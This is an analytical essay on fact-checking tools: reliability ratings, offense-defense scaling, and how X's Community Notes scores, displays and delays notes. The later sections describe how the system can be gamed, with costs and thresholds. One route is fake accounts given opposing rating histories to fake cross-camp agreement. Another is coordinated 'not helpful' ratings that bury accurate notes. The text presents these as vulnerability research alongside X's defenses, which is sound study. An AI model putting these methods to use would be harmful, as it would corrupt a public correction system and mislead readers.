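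Tilted sampling is harder to catch. If 80 percent of a senator's checkable statements are accurate, a random sample of 100 will usually give a rating within about eight points of that. If the owner draws twenty such samples and publishes only the lowest, the rating will typically be around 72 percent. Someone who rechecked all 100 statements would find every score correct. The owner could get a similar result by sampling one candidate's rally speeches and another's prepared testimony. An outsider could detect either method only if the owner had announced the sampling rule beforehand or someone else drew a fresh sample.

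The owner can also choose whom to rate. A tool that covers only the owner's opponents may contain no mistakes for anyone to find. This case belongs in the last row of the table even if the public can read every rating for free. Public access to a tool therefore deters everyone only if the tool also rates its owners and their allies. This applies whether the owner is a company, a party or a state fact-checking office.

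Forethought wrote in December 2025 that reliability tracking was more or less feasible and that early prototypes existed, but it gave no results on their accuracy. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, says that a number of useful tools for working out what's true could already exist but nobody has built them. In Forethought's podcast episode *AI for civilizational sanity*, from the same month, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discussed what reliability tracking "could look like". Forethought's case for deterrence therefore depends on reasoning about incentives, not on evidence that public figures lied less once someone started rating them.

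One useful test would check whether the scores are right, which is easiest for predictions because events show whether they were right. Forethought also proposes improving the automated scoring of single statements until engaged readers find it highly reliable, but readers may find a tool reliable because it agrees with them. A second test would check whether ratings change behavior. Researchers could score officials before and after their ratings appeared, and compare them with similar officials whose ratings nobody had published. Without the comparison group, an improvement might only show that officials had started saying less.

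### What happens as both sides spend more

AI can help liars produce more lies and help checkers check more of them. Jervis's arms race example assumed that fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of attack however much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Garfinkel and Dafoe, drops that assumption and asks how the balance changes as both sides spend more. For ground invasions and some cyberattacks, their models favor the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at higher levels.

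In their simplest example, a software program has ten vulnerabilities and two teams search for them independently. The defenders fix the ones they find, and the attackers can use any they find that the defenders missed. If the attackers find A vulnerabilities and the defenders find D, the attackers can expect to have A × (10 − D)/10 that work. When each side finds one, that is 0.9. When each finds five, it is 2.5, so more effort on both sides has helped the attackers. When each finds eight, it falls to 1.6, and when each finds all ten, it is zero. This happens because the teams mostly find different vulnerabilities when effort is low, but the defenders find nearly all of them when effort is high.

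A border wall works the same way. A wall that covers the whole border is much more than twice as good as one that covers half, because an attacker will go through the gap. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications, didn't extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Historians think cost was a significant reason for the gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, fully defending a point must stop attacks there. Second, a defender with enough money must be able to fully defend every point. Third, at lower levels of spending, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point. They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because each interceptor sometimes misses and interceptors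 get in one another's way if a ship launches too many. If five of ten missiles get through, then fifty of a hundred get through when the defender has ten times as many interceptors.

Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't analyze lying, and they left attacks that trick people, such as phishing emails, for future work. Their conditions apply only partly to lying. Liars can find gaps, since nobody checks most of what people say. But a full check stops a lie only if the audience sees the check and believes it.

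Checkers could more plausibly cover all the lies told to large audiences than all those told to individuals. A program has a limited number of vulnerabilities, but people can always make up another false claim. Because people's attention is limited, though, checkers could concentrate on claims that reach many of them. Forethought estimated that a context note would cost a few cents, and at that price checkers could afford to cover every widely read post. Checking a message written for one person costs as much but protects only that person. More spending on AI might therefore eventually favor defense in speech to large audiences, while messages tailored to individuals seem more likely to favor the attacker, as in missile defense.

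The condition about overall failure is also doubtful. Someone who wants people to give up on knowing what's true can succeed even if checkers refute every claim he makes, because readers who see many refutations may conclude that nothing they read is reliable. Forethought expects some actors to use AI in roughly this way, producing material that casts doubt on institutions and on the tools that help people understand events.

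Reputation makes it easier to defend against lies than to defend software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker whose vulnerability the defenders have already fixed loses only the effort of finding it. A named politician caught lying loses L. If L is three times g, checking a random quarter of her claims is enough to make lying unprofitable. An anonymous account has almost nothing to lose, so checkers must catch nearly every lie to deter it. This may be why Forethought described the high-honesty equilibrium only for speakers who aren't anonymous.

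But liars can also test their drafts on a public checker, as the campaign that reran its fundraising email did, and this lowers p for what they publish. Reliability ratings are somewhat harder to game this way than software that marks misleading rhetoric, because nobody can test a prediction against an event that hasn't happened.

### Using the tool, trusting it and punishing liars

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if defenders invest. The paper is about companies' computer security, but the point applies just as well to a tool that nobody uses. Forethought says most of its tools are most valuable when they reach many people, but most people won't look for them. It suggests that a product protecting people from manipulation might sell the way antivirus software does, or that social media platforms and browsers could build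 the tools in. Experts could also use them on everyone's behalf, much as forecasters use data from weather satellites that almost nobody else looks at.

Deterrence may need fewer users than protection does. If a few dozen reporters check every candidate's claims and people listen to them, p rises for all the candidates, even if no voter installs anything. But Corsi and colleagues warn that people with poor internet connections, little technical knowledge or a language barrier may be unable to use AI for defense, and a liar could target them.

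Some people may not want an accurate picture. A reader commenting on *The good, the bad and the ugly* suggested that most of the work is motivating people to seek one, because people who feel threatened often use what they say and believe to show loyalty to a group. If so, someone who wants to mislead them can start by making them afraid.

The tool people trust must also deserve that trust. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which a tool wins people's trust early and keeps it because so many people already use it. The tool might be mediocre, or its maker might call it neutral while shaping it to push an agenda. Forethought considers this the main danger for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and subject knowledge, which responsible organizations tend to have more of. As AI takes over more of the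 development, money for computing power will matter more, and irresponsible organizations can have that too. Forethought recommends making the tools open to inspection and getting good ones into use early, since some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway.

A public figure with a bad rating might sue the people who made it, and a small rating organization might drop the rating because it can't afford a legal defense. Forethought thinks a transparent method, with a clear statement that the ratings only report its results, would probably help. If it doesn't, the people who can spend the most on lawyers may face a lower p than everyone else.

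Exposure deters lying only if the liar loses something when caught. If a candidate's supporters don't care that she lied, L might be 2 instead of 30. The threshold is then 10/12, or about 0.83, so a checker that caught 80% of lies would not deter her.

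## How Community Notes works and how much it protects

X displays a Community Note under a post only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. A candidate's supporters may find such a note harder to dismiss than a correction from the other party or a newspaper they distrust, because people who share their views have approved it.

Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X, in October 2022, and notes became visible to users worldwide that December. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say they wanted to improve on company moderators and professional fact-checkers, who were too few and often took days to check a claim. They also recall that many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding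 what was misleading.

### From proposal to display

Suppose a post claims that a video shows a bombing from last night, and a contributor recognizes it as footage from two years ago. She writes a sentence or two saying so and links to a source. At first only other contributors can see her note. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0.

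The raters don't know who wrote the note. The team had planned to show authors' names, expecting readers to trust a note more if they could see an expert had written it. But contributors in early tests didn't want their names on a correction of the president. The team also came to think that a note should persuade by its sources, whoever wrote it.

The software then calculates the note's helpfulness score. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the original rules in *Birdwatch*. X displays a note that scores at least 0.40, labels one that scores −0.08 or less as not helpful, and labels everything in between "needs more ratings". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from the X team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note now needs about ten ratings in practice before X can display it. Contributors can keep rating a note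 after it appears, and a displayed note can lose its status and later regain it (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026).

In the 2022 version the software ran this calculation twice. After the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who had written too many bad notes. In the pilot this removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. A rater's record included only ratings made before a note had a label, so nobody could build a good record by copying the result, though contributors could still try to guess what others would say.

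### How the score separates agreement from popularity

When the pilot began, the team counted votes, and a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful". Baxter said in the interview that a system with public data and public code can't just add up votes, because it has to resist manipulation. Ratings may also be lopsided only because one side took part.

The team replaced the vote count with a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that people who usually disagree both rate well. It predicts each rating with this equation:

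predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global average measures how often contributors approve notes in general, and leniency is how much more or less generous one rater is than the others. The software uses past ratings, not labels of contributors as left-wing or right-wing, to place each rater and each note on a single scale that runs through zero, so people who keep approving the same notes end up close together. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

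The software looks for the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. Film-streaming services have used the same technique, matrix factorization, to learn customers' personal tastes and guess which films they will like. X uses it to find the part of a note's ratings that raters' taste and leniency don't explain, which is the note's helpfulness score.

Here is a simplified example. Suppose the global average and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater, and each rater has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. Thirty raters at +0.5 all approve a note, and ten raters at −0.5 all reject it. A vote count would give the note 75 percent approval. If h is the note's helpfulness and v its viewpoint, the two groups give two equations:

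1 = 0.2 + h + 0.5v

0 = 0.2 + h − 0.5v

Adding them gives h = 0.3, and v is then 1. The score is below 0.40, so X doesn't display the note. Now suppose 70 percent of each group approves. Both groups have an average rating of 0.7, so v is zero and h is 0.5. X displays this note, even though a smaller share of raters approved it.

In this example, helpfulness is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.2, regardless of group size. A note with unanimous support on one side would therefore need approval from only 20 percent of the other side to reach a helpfulness of 0.40. But Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that a note's viewpoint must also be less than 0.5 from zero. Here the viewpoint equals the gap between the two approval rates, so the note needs approval from more than half of the other side.

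| Approval at +0.5 | Approval at −0.5 | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 1.0 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.7 | No, too one-sided |
| 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.4 | Yes |

### When only one side rates

The example leaves out regularization, which penalizes large values so that a few ratings don't affect the results too much. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the algorithm that adds a penalty for each rating, based on the squares of the values the software has chosen. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 for helpfulness and leniency and 0.03 for viewpoints. If the raters' values stay fixed, with thirty raters on one side and ten on the other, the penalties lower the scores of the first two notes in the table to about 0.28 and 0.42, which doesn't change either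 outcome.

The penalties matter much more when only one side has rated a note. Suppose the thirty raters at +0.5 approve and nobody at −0.5 has seen the note. The only equation is then 1 = 0.2 + h + 0.5v, which many pairs of values satisfy. The ratings fit an excellent, neutral note, with h at 0.8 and v at 0, just as well as a note with no helpfulness beyond its appeal to one camp, with h at 0 and v at 1.6.

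Because the model penalizes v, the viewpoint term, less than h, the best fit puts h at about 0.33 and v at about 0.83, and X doesn't display the note. If both penalties were 0.15, h would be about 0.57 and the note would appear. The result would be the same with 3,000 raters at +0.5 as with 30. So the software treats one-sided praise mostly as a sign of a one-sided note until somebody from the other side rates it.

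This protection is weaker when the raters are closer to the middle. If the thirty raters were at +0.1, their viewpoints would explain much less of their approval. The best fit would put h at about 0.67 and v at about 0.33, and the note would pass. Passing it may be reasonable, since approval from moderate raters is better evidence of broad appeal, but the result depends on how accurately the scale measures viewpoints. X doesn't rely on the equation alone. For example, Selvam and colleagues mention a waiting period in which X gathers more ratings for a note that has provisionally passed.

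### What a displayed note does for readers

Baxter argues that bridging should produce accurate notes because people who disagree about politics tend to approve the same note only when it is accurate. There is some evidence for this. Miller and colleagues cite work by Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97 percent entirely accurate. Health may be an easy case, though, because a contributor can often link to a trial or an official dataset. Notes about who started a border clash may be less accurate.

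Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to test whether notes protect people's beliefs. All respondents saw potentially misleading tweets, and a random subset also saw a contributor's note. In December 2021, people who saw notes that the bridging algorithm had picked were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. The figure was 22 percent for notes that the 84 percent rule had picked.

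That comparison probably overstates the benefit of bridging, because the team used the same survey to choose its algorithm, and the algorithm that does best in a survey has usually had some luck. In a new survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents, notes reduced agreement by about 26 percent. The effect may have been smaller than in the earlier survey partly because the new one also allowed notes that scored too low for display.

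The notes had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80 percent of Democrats and only close to half of Republicans found them helpful. But when Wojcik and colleagues asked whether the tweet as a whole was accurate, instead of whether its specific claim was right, they found no significant change. They suspect that readers accept that a figure is wrong and still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

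### Effects on spread

Twitter also ran a randomized experiment during people's normal use of the site. Users who could see notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts that had them than users who couldn't.

For *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues collected 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They matched posts whose notes X had displayed with similar posts whose notes it had not displayed, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time of display. On average, displaying a note reduced later reposts by 62 percent. The reduction was 38.6 percent in the first hour and reached 68.2 percent by the twelfth.

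Slaughter and colleagues, whose result Miller and colleagues cite, estimated that notes reduced reposts by 46 percent. They compared posts that received notes with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of similar posts without notes. Neither figure comes from a randomized experiment. X may have left some of the comparison posts without notes because the case against them was weaker, and such posts might have spread differently anyway. Chuai and colleagues found no sign of such a difference in the hours before notes appeared, so this is a smaller worry.

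The two estimates are larger than the one from Twitter's experiment, perhaps because they include the reposts that a person's followers would have made if she had reposted. Twitter's experiment measured only individual choices, since users who weren't shown notes could keep spreading the same posts.

Notes reduced reposts by about 56 percent for posts from accounts with more followers and 69 percent for those with fewer. Truong and colleagues describe the consensus on notes' effects as weak, particularly for a post's early spread and for posts from influential users.

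### Effects on the people who post

Notes also put some pressure on authors to delete their posts. In the 2024 data, users deleted 17.3 percent of posts with displayed notes and 9.8 percent of posts without them. After adjusting for other differences, Chuai and colleagues estimated that a displayed note roughly doubled the odds of deletion.

But someone can delete one post and keep misleading people in others. In the preprint *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. They compared these with accounts that had posts on which contributors had proposed notes that X didn't display. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1 percent relative to the comparison accounts,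 with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +2.6 percent. The number of posts that a GPT model judged misleading didn't detectably change either.

The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand later posted 10.2 percent more than comparable accounts. The study also gives weaker evidence that their misleading posts rose by 8.3 percent. These may be people who gain attention from a public fight, or who see the note as an attack on their side. They probably lose very little when a note exposes them, which would weaken its deterrent effect.

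The study doesn't rule out a more general deterrent effect, because the comparison accounts also post on a platform where notes exist, and someone who drops a false claim for fear of a note never enters the data. But it is evidence against the idea that notes reform the people who receive them. This matters because the roughly 36 percent of corrected accounts that had more than one noted post received 76 percent of the corrections in the data.

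### Notes that never appear

Readers never see most of the notes that contributors write. Selvam and colleagues report that, of the 1.85 million notes proposed by January 2025, 7.9 percent had the rating needed for display, 4.0 percent were labeled "not helpful", and 88.1 percent needed more ratings.

The designers partly intended for only a low share of proposed notes to appear. Baxter pointed out that not every proposed note is accurate and well written, and some say that a post is not misleading and needs no correction. Contributors also often propose several notes on the same post, so the share of posts that get a visible note is higher than the share of notes that appear. Truong and colleagues put the share of posts at 13.55 percent, counting only posts with at least one proposed note.

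But many of the missing notes would have been useful. Truong and colleagues cite research on misleading posts for which contributors had written accurate notes. In 74 percent of these cases, X never showed users the note.

A shortage of raters explains some of this. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes that needed more ratings had fewer than ten, so X couldn't have displayed them however good they were. But more ratings wouldn't solve the whole problem. Miller and colleagues also report that, among notes by human writers that had at least ten ratings or had already received a final label, about 10 percent were rated helpful and 9 percent not helpful, which leaves four in five unresolved.

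Some unresolved notes are mediocre, and others concern questions on which the camps won't agree. Baxter said that no note appears if people who usually disagree can't find one they all accept. Coleman defended this, arguing that a correct note that readers consider biased informs nobody and may damage trust in all the others. Notes on polarizing subjects do get through, often because they make a checkable point, such as the date of a video.

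A drawback of this caution is that readers can't tell an unresolved post from one that nobody has disputed. Readers who are used to seeing notes may take the absence of one as a mild endorsement.

Truong and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many helpful notes the algorithm fails to display. They assigned each invented note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each invented rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then ran X's published code on the simulated ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. In larger simulations, with ratings as thinly spread as they are on X, it consistently missed more than 40 percent, even though every rater was honest. When raters varied a lot in leniency, it missed more than 80 percent.

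The larger simulations also made the opposite error of displaying unhelpful notes. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those displayed were unhelpful by the simulation's standard. This seems to conflict with the 97 percent accuracy on COVID-19, but part of the explanation may be that the simulation counted notes as unhelpful if they fell short on a numerical scale, which could include accurate but slanted notes. Simulated raters also don't read the notes or follow their links, as real people sometimes do. The simulations are better evidence that sparse ratings cause mistakes than of how often X makes them.

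Participation is also a concern. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024, and people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. X began allowing AI note writers in September 2025, and they have since helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86 percent.

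### Notes that appear too late

Chuai and colleagues' 2024 study found that, among posts with a displayed note, the note appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post went up. The average was 61.4 hours because some notes took days. These posts got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about 6.25 hours. Truong and colleagues cite a shorter average delay of 26 hours, from data that run to January 2025, but that is still well after reposting peaks.

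The 62 percent reduction applies only to reposts made after the note appears. If a post's reposting rate halves roughly every 6.25 hours, about 13 percent of its reposts are still to come after the 18.1-hour delay, so the note reduces the total by only about 8 percent. The same note appearing after three hours would reduce the total by about 44 percent. Early notes also seem to prevent a larger share of the remaining reposts. In the 2024 data, notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68 percent, compared with 46 percent for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours.

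Bridging causes some of the delay, because people from more than one camp have to come across a note before it can appear. Lowering the threshold would make notes appear sooner, but more weak notes would appear too. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes to avoid displaying bad ones, because a bad note would harm the community and the company's reputation.

### Versions on other platforms

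Other large platforms have copied the system. According to *Beyond Community Notes*, the companies say their versions build on X's published algorithm, but none publishes its own code or data.

| Platform | Name | Pilot announced | Where it stands in 2026 | Public code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Community Notes | January 2021 | Worldwide | Yes |
| YouTube | Notes | June 2024 | Still testing | No |
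| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Community Notes | January 2025 | Full launch in the US only | No |
| TikTok | Footnotes | April 2025 | Still testing | No |

Meta has gone furthest, ending its third-party fact-checking program in the United States when it introduced notes. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, says the company has begun testing in 16 Latin American countries, including Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela. People in these countries can sign up as contributors, but Meta won't publish notes or drop its fact-checkers there until it is confident the system works well.

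Meta's rules differ from X's in some details. A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. A contributor must submit ten ratings before any of them count. For two weeks, a published note can disappear and return as more ratings come in, and then its status locks. The author of a post can't remove a note but can ask other contributors to review it. Meta also notifies some people who commented on or reposted a post before its note appeared, which could partly make up for the delay.

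Meta had about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes in the first months after its March 2025 launch, and it published about 6 percent of the notes. TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors in July 2025. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, Meta had reportedly admitted more than 250,000 by then, but nobody outside the companies can check how much these people contribute. Nearly all the evidence on accuracy, spread and delay therefore comes from X, and it may not apply to Meta, where notes have replaced the old fact-checking program for Americans.

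### Why the system is hard to turn against a rival

Suppose a campaign tries to damage an opponent by writing a Community Note under her post and asking its most loyal supporters to rate it as helpful. In the simplified example, thirty ratings from one side didn't get a note displayed, and thirty thousand wouldn't either. The campaign also needs approval from people who usually disagree with its supporters, and the simplest way to get it is to write something accurate, well sourced and polite. A false note would have to get past the people with the strongest reasons to find the mistake. The system is therefore asymmetric in Scott Alexander's sense, at least for points that fit in a short note and that the other camp is willing to concede.

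The campaign also can't choose its audience, as an advertiser can by sending one message to worried pensioners and another to students. A note has the same wording wherever the post appears, so the opponent and her supporters can read it and rate it down if it is unfair. Notes are anonymous, so the campaign can't build a reputation with them. X's notes and ratings are public after 48 hours, so owning the tool gives much less private knowledge than owning a manipulation detector or a private set of reliability ratings.

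The campaign can still choose which posts to correct. If its volunteers write notes only about the opponent's mistakes, every note may be true while the overall picture is one-sided. Reliability ratings that cover only the owner's rivals have the same problem, but here the opponent's volunteers can write notes too. The side with more volunteers would still have an advantage. The public ratings could also show campaign staff which corrections the opponent's supporters accept, and so which of the opponent's claims are weakest even among those supporters. The opponent's staff can run the same analysis.

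Requiring agreement also gives each side something close to a veto. In the simplified example, a note with unanimous support on one side still needs support from more than half of the other side. If enough people reject every note critical of their own candidate, they can keep accurate notes off her posts. They can do this without coordinating, although groups can also organize to block notes or fake agreement. On Meta's platforms, a campaign can also keep a misleading claim free of notes by paying to run it as an ad, because contributors can't add notes to ads.

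## How Community Notes can be gamed, and what AI note writers change

X's software infers contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can give each one a different rating history to make them look like people from opposing camps. If all the accounts then approve the same note, the software registers agreement among people who usually disagree, although one person cast every rating. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

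### Faking agreement

Four of the seven researchers behind the paper work on Community Notes at X, and the lead author had been an intern there. They simulated the attack using X's public data, without affecting live notes. In one test, 100 invented accounts spread from −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale, far enough apart to look like two groups with different viewpoints.

The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and estimated how many extra ratings would lift each one's helpfulness score above 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

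| Note's score beforehand | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 percent assumes that an attacker can place accounts anywhere on the scale. Within the range that the invented accounts reached, the figure is 7.0 percent. Most of the vulnerable notes are close to the threshold, so ten accounts could push a borderline note over it, but not a note that honest contributors had clearly rejected. Some borderline notes are good but lack support. However, notes that one camp loves and the other dislikes or hasn't seen are also within reach, since they scored about 0.3 in the earlier examples. A campaign would probably choose that kind.

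Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30.50. Ten accounts need phone numbers at about $3 a month each, and the labor for ten ratings costs about 50 cents. The estimate excludes the ratings that build the accounts' histories. In the simulation each account cast 100 of these, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same wage. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate. But an attacker could reuse the accounts, and even the full total of about $80 is tiny for a campaign.

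The analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The software in effect draws a line through the ratings, with raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis, and the helpfulness score is the line's height at zero. If everyone who approved a note is near −0.5 and someone at −1 rejects it, the line climbs steeply between those points and ends up higher at zero. This is arguably a flaw in the method even if no one exploits it.

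### X's safeguards and the limits of the test

These figures apply only to the core equation. X has other defenses, some of which become more effective as an attacker reuses accounts. One looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings. Another recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this adds little protection because the attack is designed to fake support from both sides.

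After finding the weakness, the team added a filter that uses ratings X has solicited. X invites some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications or a feed called "Needs Your Help". The filter recalculates a note's score from the invited ratings alone, and X doesn't display the note if that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. An attacker can't choose which accounts X invites, so if X invited 1 percent of contributors to rate a given note, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, and the cost would rise to about $3,000.

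Other defenses would burden honest contributors more. X could require older accounts, make people prove they aren't bots before each rating, or raise the display threshold, but these changes would exclude some contributors or delay good notes.

The test also held everyone else's ratings fixed. In practice, a displayed note attracts more ratings, and a bad one may lose its place. That may happen too late, because posts get so many of their reposts in the first few hours. A false note that stays up for one afternoon may do most of the damage its author wanted. Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. The researchers added ratings one at a time, picking the best at each step, which can miss a combination that needs fewer ratings. Their estimates are therefore better evidence that the core equation needs protection than they are of how often someone could beat the complete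 system.

### Burying a true note

Someone can hide an accurate note without using accounts that pretend to belong to another camp. Using the simplified example from the previous section, suppose ten people on each side have rated an accurate note and seven on each side approve, so it scores 0.5 and X displays it. If five more people on one side rate it "not helpful", that side's approval falls from 70 to 47 percent, the score falls to 0.38, and X removes the note. If nine people on each side had approved, removing it would take thirteen such ratings.

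A slanted note that all ten people on one side and one of the ten on the other approve needs nine more approvals, all from accounts that seem to belong to the side that dislikes it. Burying a note takes a similar number of ratings, but a campaign can get them from its own supporters, who may sincerely dislike the note. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could also bring down many displayed notes in their data. X makes this slightly harder by letting the scores of some displayed notes fall to 0.39 before it removes them.

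Truong and colleagues simulated the same problem across the whole system, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters were honest about weak notes but marked down any note good enough to display. When about 12 percent of raters did this every time, even without coordinating, the algorithm stopped displaying helpful notes altogether. X's filter for raters who often disagree with the final result worked while there were few bad raters. Above about 12 percent, the bad raters changed the results, so their ratings no longer looked unusual.

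To suppress notes that favored one side by marking down only those notes, coordinated raters had to make up about 20 percent of all raters. At that share, the algorithm displayed about 1 percent of the targeted notes, down from about 20 percent, while notes favoring the other side were unaffected. When the honest raters were also polarized, or chose which notes to rate according to their own side, a coordinated group of between 5 and 19 percent was enough to suppress nine in ten helpful notes on the targeted side.

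X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, and 12 percent of them is about 138,000 people. Few groups could recruit that many. A campaign focused on one candidate's posts has an easier job because it needs only a large enough share of the people who rate notes on those posts.

In the simulations, bad raters also barely changed how many unhelpful notes appeared. But they were only trying to suppress good notes, so this isn't evidence that promoting a false note is hard. A better way to compare suppression and promotion is by what each attack requires and what happens afterward.

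Promoting a false note requires fake accounts with prepared histories, and if it succeeds, the note reaches a large audience that includes the people most likely to object. Real people can bury a true note, and most readers never learn that it existed. X's new filter can stop a note from appearing but can't restore one that hostile raters have buried, so it helps only against promotion. X could in principle display notes that invited raters like and other raters reject, but that would give more power to whoever designs the invitations.

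Showing a false note probably does more harm than failing to show a true one, because the false note seems to have the approval of both camps. But for a campaign that wants to protect its own candidate, suppressing notes is safer and easier to deny.

### Public code and data

X publishes its Community Notes code and ratings, which made synthetic consensus easier to plan because anyone can use them to work out where each note and rater falls on the viewpoint scale. Selvam and colleagues also trained a small model to predict a note's position and score from its text. Processing every note for this purpose would cost at most $20.

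The same openness let Stanford researchers work on the weakness, and X released its fix as part of the public code. Truong and colleagues also used that code for their simulations. Public data may also help people notice an attack. Anyone can see if notes favoring one side suddenly stop appearing, although this is harder to see when the software has misjudged which side a note favors.

If X kept its code and data secret, attackers would lose an inexpensive model of the system, but their main expense was phone numbers, and a group of partisans can suppress notes without reading any code. Meta uses the same core method, so attackers may be able to apply some of what they learn from X's data to Meta's platforms, where outsiders can't check which safeguards exist. Openness therefore seems to help defenders more than attackers, provided the company fixes the problems outsiders find.

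The 48-hour delay before X publishes ratings keeps attackers from seeing current ratings, but it also delays independent researchers. By the time they can look for an attack, the post has usually done most of its spreading.

### How AI note writers get access

AI note writers are automated accounts that propose notes for human contributors to rate. Outside developers can run them through a public interface. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, describe the rules.

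A new AI writer first submits practice notes that don't go to raters. X checks the latest 50. At least 95 percent must have working links, and an automated classifier must find at least 98 percent free of harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether people will judge that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the writer's notes must score above the 20th percentile of displayed notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the 5th percentile.

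None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so a polite note with a working link and a false claim could pass all of them. Human raters have to catch the false claim, and they see a label saying that AI wrote the note.

After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its record. X subtracts the number of the writer's notes rated "not helpful" from the number displayed, then divides by its total number of notes, excluding recent ones that few people have rated. A writer that scores 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20 percent may submit the maximum of 500. If eight of a writer's last ten decided notes were "not helpful", its limit falls to two a day. Human writers average about 1.4 percent on a similar measure, which would allow an AI writer five notes a day.

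AI writers can also only write about posts on lists that X gives them. These are posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or doing something similar, such as asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day, and the largest has about 24,000 and is open only to writers with a strong record. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published a note for rating.

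X runs the largest AI note writer, Community Writer, and has published its software. Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, searches the web, drafts several notes and discards the weak ones. It follows the same access rules as outside writers, and human ratings decide whether its notes appear. Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, it wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones, and its notes received 22 percent of all ratings.

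### Why comparisons with human writers disagree

Two outside studies compared AI notes with human ones and reached different results about which X displays more often. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, studied every note from September 2025 to March 2026, 31,464 by AI writers and 392,451 by people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

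| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, all notes (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, among notes with a final verdict (Purnell) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Displayed, notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Mean helpfulness score from raters who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged. People can write about any post, including ones few others have seen. Nearly 18 percent of their notes say the post isn't misleading, which AI writers can't do. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer covered, X displayed human notes about twice as often as it did overall in Purnell's data. X's quotas also keep the weakest AI writers from adding many notes to the total.

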